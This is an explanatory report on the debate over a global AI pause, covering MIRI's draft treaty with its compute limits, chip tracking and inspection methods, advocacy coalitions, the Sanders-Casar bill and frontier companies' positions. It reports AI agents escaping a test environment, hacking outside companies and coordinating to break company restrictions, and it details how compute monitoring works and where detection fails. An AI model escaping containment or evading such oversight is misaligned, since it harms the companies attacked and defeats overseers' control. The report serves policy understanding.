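# Who supports and who opposes a global AI pause or control regime

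## What would a global AI pause or control regime require, and of whom?

A global AI pause is a proposed halt, in every country at once, to the training of AI systems more capable than those that already exist. A control regime is the set of international rules, monitoring and penalties that would enforce such a halt or a milder limit. Most supporters want a pause or control regime because they fear superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all tasks, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it. The proposals therefore concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train and run them. As of December 2026, no such global limit is in force.

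The public debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). No pause followed, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected the companies to stop, blaming a "race to the bottom" among them. Politicians did react, with congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

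### Four different demands

Public debate since then has often confused four demands: a pause, pacing, a superintelligence ban and a standing control regime. They differ in what they forbid, how long they forbid it and who has to stop, so a person can consistently support one and reject another.

The clearest case of a pause is the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted AI companies to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. The organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to end all AI research or take existing products off the market. Companies could in principle arrange a pause among themselves. An article in the legal publication Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer that expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. According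 to the article, however, uncertainty about antitrust law discourages such cooperation.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Fortune (2026) noted that the wording was careful and slightly vague, but CNN's wire report, published by ABC13 Houston as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described a demand to slow development.

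People who want to slow AI development may still reject a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One pacing measure at Anthropic is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), likened this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

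A superintelligence ban forbids one kind of system and has no set end date. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, or what companies may train in the meantime. Read literally, it would allow a company to build a larger model every year as long as none was superintelligent, but nobody knows in advance where that threshold is.

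A standing control regime is meant to address that problem. It binds states, which bind their companies, for as long as the treaty lasts. Such a regime could enforce a pause, a ban or a speed limit, so a person's support for a ban does not show how much enforcement they would accept. An early attempt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A much more detailed draft has since come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

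### How the MIRI draft treaty would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join them. At first, those two governments would be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and review training day to day, and either government could veto its decisions.

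Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

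These limits are strict enough to prohibit training some existing models again. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which is more than ten times the treaty's ceiling. The 2023 letter, by comparison, set its upper limit at GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would also be illegal to train again. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computing goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Most of the burden would fall on AI companies, which could go on selling their existing models but would lose the more capable successors that their investors are paying for. The technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

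A training limit would achieve little if developers could train in secret, so the draft also regulates the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but they would need approval for every transfer, with 14 days' notice, and could scrap broken chips only under supervision. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller owners, such as universities, might have to move their machines. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

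The number 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a hidden cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small violations are therefore possible, but large ones would take a long time unless someone links many small clusters together.

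Finding the chips is harder than choosing the threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of 10,000 H100s from signs such as its power supply and waste heat. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Chip makers would face restrictions on production, sales and research. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and a factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to countries outside the treaty would be denied by default, and the Executive Council could cap yearly output. The research rules would also forbid designing faster or more efficient AI chips, which is most of what the industry competes on. The supply chain is narrow enough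 to make such monitoring plausible. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for them. Because the industry is so concentrated, a few very large companies would bear a very large loss.

Operators of declared sites would have to accept permanent inspection through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and possibly remote off-switches. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. With 2025 methods, training needs far more data traffic between chips than inference does, so slow cables could allow inference but prevent training. If inspectors still could not tell which was happening, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Militaries and intelligence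 agencies also own clusters above the threshold and would have to let outsiders check them. The drafters offer them more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but admit that other parties may find this special treatment unfair.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But each one needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could refuse an inspection on its own soil. The draft relies on other sources of information to make up for this. Both governments would run their own intelligence efforts with full access to the technical body's data, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

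The limits on research are probably the most unusual part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that such limits are normally a bad idea. They argue that these are needed because better algorithms have cut the computation required for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, the 16-chip threshold would have to shrink just as fast to keep capabilities under the same limit. It would fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a single H100 after four, which is roughly the power of a home computer. The drafters do not want inspectors in people's homes and doubt that such inspections would work.

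The drafters would therefore have governments restrict research into more capable or cheaper general-purpose training, into training methods that could escape monitored facilities, and into AI chips and their manufacture. For work that the technical body classes as prohibited, the ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The restrictions would affect a small group of people. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, while the leading conferences draw about 70,000 people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in former AI labs. Some researchers would no longer be able to work in their field, and the drafters suggest paying them to do other work, as Western governments did for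 Soviet weapons scientists.

One assumption behind these controls now looks outdated. In August 2025 the drafters judged that running existing models could not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, controls would have to cover inference too and would become more invasive. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry. If that is right, a treaty signed now would need inspectors who can see what running models are working on, and the burden would extend from the companies that train AI to the far larger number that use it.

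A government under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the facilities. They could take these actions against countries that never signed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The treaty has no expiry date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and could still be targeted afterwards.

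Under the proposed treaty, states that are behind in AI would have no seat on the council at first and no right to train their own frontier models. They would need American and Chinese consent to buy chip-making equipment, and would lose legal access to AI chips if they refused to join. In exchange for joining, they could own and use chips under supervision, and would face a smaller risk from a superintelligence built by someone else. The drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead. They also write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and sketch a gradual route to one that begins with joint declarations and hotlines.

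### Who pays, and who can refuse

Nearly all of these costs fall on identifiable companies, professions and governments, while the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone. This pattern of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits tends to favour those who bear the costs. Suppose a city wants to ban night flights. Two hundred thousand residents would sleep slightly better, and one cargo airline would lose its business. The airline sends lawyers to every hearing, but hardly any residents attend because each has so little to gain. The flights may well continue even if the residents' combined gain is larger than the airline's loss.

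The comparison is imperfect because survival is a large benefit to everyone. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and anyone who believed that figure would have good reason to attend the hearing. But the danger is uncertain and no one would see the disaster that was avoided, whereas a chip maker can calculate its lost sales this quarter.

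Voting rules give opponents a second advantage. A winning coalition is a group large enough to get a decision adopted, and a blocking coalition is one large enough to stop it. Suppose replacing the boiler in an apartment building requires votes from seven of its ten owners. Those seven must agree on a model, a price and a contractor. Four owners can block the replacement without agreeing on anything else. One might be short of money, another might be planning to sell, the third might like the old boiler and the fourth might want a heat pump.

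The draft treaty needs the support of both the United States and China, so either government can block it alone. Taiwan and the Netherlands also matter because the chip controls depend on TSMC and ASML. Once the treaty was in force, relaxing its limits would also take consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place until the other withdrew.

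## Who wants a pause or a ban, and do they want the same thing?

People who fear human extinction from AI are too few to pass a law on their own, let alone a treaty, so in 2026 they sought and found allies among labour unions, churches, parents' groups, left-wing politicians and nationalist conservatives. On 15 September, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The conference aimed to get Congress to act faster on AI, Javaid (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. It is much less clear that the attendees all wanted the same law.

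### What the supporters are worried about

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on AI mainly because they fear extinction or loss of control. PauseAI is a network of volunteers who write to politicians and hold protests. It has thousands of supporters, is organised in more than 15 countries and has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, according to two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe their London protest, which had 300 participants, as the largest on AI safety so far. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. ControlAI drafts policy and briefs lawmakers. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), calls on governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning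 shot". The Future of Life Institute has far more money than PauseAI. It planned to spend up to $8 million on a single advertising campaign in five US states, according to Hardin (2026) in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*.

Unions want workers to have a say in when and how employers introduce AI. They also want stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, which matters a great deal to members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Child-safety groups such as Parents RISE! worry about chatbots that children become attached to. Among religious groups, the G20 Interfaith Forum, in *Keep the Future Human*, singled out the harm that AI systems may do to young people. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* puts more weight on human dignity, but it also calls for the law to forbid systems that nobody can control.

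The politicians also complain about power. Sanders says "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Some conservatives see an attack on the family. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had already signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence.

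### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute organised, is the fullest statement of what these groups have in common. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans in January without knowing beforehand who else was coming. They included conservative academics and union representatives. Hardin reports that the participants wrote the text over several in-person workshops and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) shows that the institute itself wrote the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" humans. The institute published the declaration on 4 March.

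The declaration has 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34. They fall under five themes:

- **Keeping humans in charge:** seven principles, including off-switches, independent oversight and the clause on superintelligence.
- **Avoiding concentration of power:** no AI monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies.
- **Protecting the human experience:** safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content and protection for children.
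- **Human agency and liberty:** no legal personhood for AI, and control over one's own data.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** legal liability for developers, with criminal penalties for some executives.

The signatories are 908 people and 313 organisations. The individuals include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Bannon and Beck. The organisations include PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. The figure of 313 slightly overstates the organisational support, because the list printed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) contains several duplicates, as well as a photography business and an online marketing firm.

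The clause headed "No Superintelligence Race" repeats, almost word for word, the demand in the institute's 2025 statement that superintelligence not be developed without "broad scientific consensus" that this can happen "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Another clause rules out AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A third requires review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt. The declaration does not define superintelligence, set a computing threshold, or call for a treaty or a halt to training ordinary frontier models.

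Signing also commits an organisation to little. Signatories to the ratified text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, added its own statement listing eight policies it wants. These include policies on bargaining rights, copyright, training, civil rights and government procurement, but none concerns superintelligence. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, expects some of the liability and competition provisions to need more work. Counting all 313 organisations as supporters of a ban would therefore be a mistake.

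### Bills in Washington and London

The bill that Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 is much more specific. His co-sponsor is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, gave the sponsors' reasons. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that AI systems had escaped their control and hacked other companies. It also said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that staff took nearly two weeks to discover it. All three companies had promised to halt or delay development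 if their safeguards fell behind, but in the sponsors' view none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. The ban would also cover "precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions.

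Other advanced AI development would stop temporarily, until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a review process. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if anyone had built a superintelligence, oversee its destruction. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

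The bill's effect would depend on how officials read its definitions. "Match or exceed" across a "broad range" of tasks is a lower standard than outperforming humans at nearly everything, and some of today's frontier models might already meet it and have some of the precursor characteristics. Casar insists that the bill would not pause all AI, and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a strict department could use the text to take existing products off the market, while a lenient one could let companies come very close to superintelligence.

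Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. They will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

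Britain has a parallel bill (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), sponsored by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, roughly one in twenty, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills seldom become law without government help. Ministers were exploring other interventions (BriefTea, *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*), but a month later they still could not agree how far rules should go or which risks to address (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

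Sobel is also pursuing ordinary regulation. He chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he asks for "proportionate" rules aimed at the riskiest uses.

### Five points on which they differ

All these campaigns oppose superintelligence on present terms. They differ once someone has to write the rule.

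| | PauseAI | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Training the most capable general-purpose systems | Superintelligence and certain dangerous designs | Superintelligence and its precursors; for now, other advanced development too |
| For how long | Until people know how to keep superintelligence safe and under control | Until its two conditions are met | The ban is permanent, the pause temporary |
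| Must it be global? | Yes, through a binding treaty | Not addressed | No, but the US must seek a worldwide ban |
| Who enforces it | A standing international body | Independent overseers, not named | A new US department |
| What would end it | Evidence that superintelligence is controllable | Scientific consensus and public support | For the pause, new federal rules; for the ban, only a new law |

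The last row matters most. If Congress passed the bill and the department opened and had its rules ready after eighteen months, the pause would end on schedule, even if nobody had learned anything about controlling a superintelligence. PauseAI would want the pause to continue, although it would have served its purpose under the bill. The permanent ban would remain, but developers could again build systems close to its limit with the department's approval.

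People who agree about the present danger also disagree about whether a ban should be permanent. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence in 2060 can sign the declaration, but would have to think hard before supporting a permanent ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, for example, signed the declaration. When the bill came out, the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the problem seriously but did not endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

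PauseAI's organisers think a country that pauses alone has "no long-term answer". Sanders and Casar would start with a pause in the United States, though Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That argument could be awkward for the coalition's nationalists. Trump told the UN General Assembly that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and a treaty with foreign inspectors is easy to attack in those terms.

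Conditions for ending a halt can also have little to do with safety. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. According to Gizmodo, it would last until Congress had passed laws on the approval of AI models, electricity prices, climate change, job losses and the sharing of AI's economic gains. Whether a company meets the rules on electricity prices has no bearing on whether its models are safe.

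### Would the coalition pass the pause that safety advocates want?

The data-centre bill prompted the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht to argue that safety advocates were backing the wrong coalition. In *Press Play To Continue*, he accepts their view of the risks for the sake of argument, but claims that they should still oppose a pause.

A bill usually needs 60 of the 100 US senators to get past a filibuster, and Leicht argues ("Clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators") that ideas uniting only the far left and the populist right rarely win that many. The same alliance had done well against attempts to override state AI laws, but it only had to block those, whereas passing a law requires agreement on its contents. Moderates can also look sensible at little political risk by condemning a pause. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, both Democrats, attacked the data-centre bill within hours,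 and insults from their side included "idiocy" and "China First".

Even if the coalition won, people who worry about extinction would be its weakest members, because larger lobbies represent concerns about jobs, wealth and the environment. Suppose a draft combined a cap on training, a ban on chip exports, approval before release and a fund for displaced workers, and its sponsors had to drop one part to win the last few votes. Unions would defend the fund, and parents' groups would defend approval before release. Hardly any organised voters would miss the export ban, though the training cap may achieve little without it.

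Leicht thinks timing makes this worse. A domestic moratorium could pass before the next presidential primaries, whereas a treaty would take years. Politicians who want to campaign on having beaten big tech would pass the moratorium and leave the treaty for later. The United States would then have paused alone, and chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence.

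Leicht argues that that outcome would be worse than no pause at all, because present conditions are unusually good. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can find, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht would keep this arrangement and add transparency and whistleblower rules first, then independent audits, then narrow laws for the problems the audits reveal.

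The step from a lone American pause to a loss of control over AI is the most open to challenge. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, another country could not quickly replace what it now buys from Nvidia and TSMC, and export controls could keep it short of hardware for some time. Leicht replies that supply chains eventually move and that plenty of chips are already abroad. The disagreement is partly about how much time a lone pause would gain, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

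The September bill is a first, partial test of Leicht's predictions. It centres on loss of control, which Leicht had expected jobs and anti-tech feeling to crowd out, and it keeps export controls. But the American pause would begin without a treaty, as Leicht had feared. The bill has also not yet been through serious negotiation, when the safety provisions would be most at risk.

Leicht had argued that moderates would not offer a milder version of the pause. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a gentler one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The act is weak evidence against Leicht because it would not slow anyone's AI training.

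PauseAI's organisers answer some of the same objections. They agree with Leicht that a treaty is essential. Da Rui and Fournes list five things they think it would require: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready to use, and an organised movement ready to use a sudden opportunity. The organisers leave elite agreement and the technical plan mostly to experts and policy groups, and work on the other three.

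Da Rui and Fournes's main evidence for the value of a public mandate is an anecdote. At a conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. A politician who already agrees needs letters from voters who will remember the issue at the next election, not a better briefing. Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a means to an end and would drop it if something better came along. In the meantime, they argue, a movement needs one clear demand, and voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law, including the audits that Leicht prefers. They also think that calling a pause impossible is self-fulfilling, because it discourages people from trying.

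This is a reasonable case for building a movement, but it is less convincing about who will control the final bill. If an AI disaster suddenly made a pause popular, legislators would bargain with unions that have millions of members, as well as with a group whose biggest protest drew 300 people. Da Rui and Fournes know that timing is against them, since a movement has to exist before the opportunity comes, and they wrote that their money would last only until October 2026.

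### A broad alliance or a narrow one

Supporters of a pause have argued for years about whether to join forces with people who mainly object to AI's effects on jobs, copyright or the environment. The case for doing so is largely that a pause needs more supporters. Few voters get excited about model registries or tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI companies can easily outspend the people who do. Successful movements have usually combined quiet lobbying with mass campaigns and allies who had their own reasons to join. Even a clumsy coalition might slow AI down a little, which would be worthwhile to someone who expects catastrophe.

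Opponents of a broad alliance fear that it will use up its influence on rules unrelated to extinction, and they also worry about violence. Da Rui and Fournes describe the wider anti-AI scene as inflammatory and occasionally "violence-infused", and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or use tactics that damage PauseAI's longer-term aims. They welcome supporters from many parts of society, but want them to unite around catastrophic risk and a pause rather than a general dislike of AI. They are also wary of being mistaken for local opponents of data centres, whom parts of the industry try to portray as saboteurs or foreign agents.

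The distinction is unclear in practice, since PauseAI signed the declaration alongside unions and parents' groups. The Future of Life Institute has gone much further in combining concerns, putting children, jobs, monopolies and superintelligence into one document and inviting people to sign for whichever reason they like.

The partners disagree about how powerful AI is. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wants lawmakers to recognise AI's limitations, and denies that it can replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. PauseAI fears a system that could replace nearly everyone. The two can sign the same declaration, but they might react very differently to the next impressive model.

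A pause on training would also do little for most of the allies. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, companies could go on selling their existing models. Employers could use those models to cut staff, children could still become attached to chatbots, and data centres would still need electricity. Conversely, an AI company could satisfy many of the coalition's members by paying for its training data, bargaining with the unions, protecting children and running on clean power, while continuing to train larger models.

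## Why do the leading AI companies disagree about slowing down?

In the second half of 2026, some of the companies with the most to lose from an AI slowdown asked governments to help bring one about. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, support slowing down. Meta and the chip maker Nvidia oppose it. All four would earn more in the short run by going faster, so that incentive alone cannot explain the split. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a slowdown would cost some of them far more than others.

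### From a staff letter to the Security Council

Anthropic moved first, calling on 4 June for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of acceleration, to say that the industry might have to slow down.

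A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists senior signatories including Amodei, two of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

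The signatories wrote that they went to the government because "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Some of them wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

In early September OpenAI published a policy statement asking Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also promised to advocate international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). The company said it would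 work with rival labs with or without government support.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Eleven days later, he and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. He and Altman also wanted safeguards against one company or country holding all of AI's power (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Altman told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). These requests for standards and cooperation fell well short of a pause. At the same meeting, the US representative rejected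 any new global governance structure.

### What Amodei proposes

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. By September he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace". He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, as models increasingly helped to build the next generation, and the OpenAI incident had convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might take over much of the internet.

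Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant faults, and he believes that even a year or two of extra work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

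Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. In the first, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, including during training. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had done so too.

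In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to produce less, or more slowly, risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei says some of this needs government support. The US government has refused to grant an antitrust waiver. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

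On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, explained what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and could block a release or an internal training run.
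3. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Regulators would set capability thresholds, and block models that reached them without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and applies only to work on making future models more capable, so its staff can use a new model for safety and security research from the first day.

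Parekh thinks that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could stop a company from training a model if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards, even without imminent danger. On paper, this would transfer a lot of power from the companies to the state, and it goes well beyond the evaluators and voluntary coordination that received most of the attention in September.

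Amodei no longer objects to slowing down, as he did in January, but he still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism is consistent with his position only if one distinguishes having the means to pause from wanting to pause now.

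Whether a law slows AI development or stops it depends partly on where the thresholds are set. Suppose an agency set one just above today's best models, and nobody found adequate safeguards for three years. Companies could train nothing more capable during that time, so the law would in effect impose a pause. If the threshold were high or the safeguards easy to demonstrate, the law might barely affect them. Amodei's principles do not specify which of these would happen.

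### Why two firms race when both would rather slow down

If Amodei and Altman think AI development is going too fast, why don't they just slow down? Landymore (2026) raised this question sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, pretending to wish that somebody had the power to intervene. The usual answer is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by ignoring the common interest, whatever the other side does.

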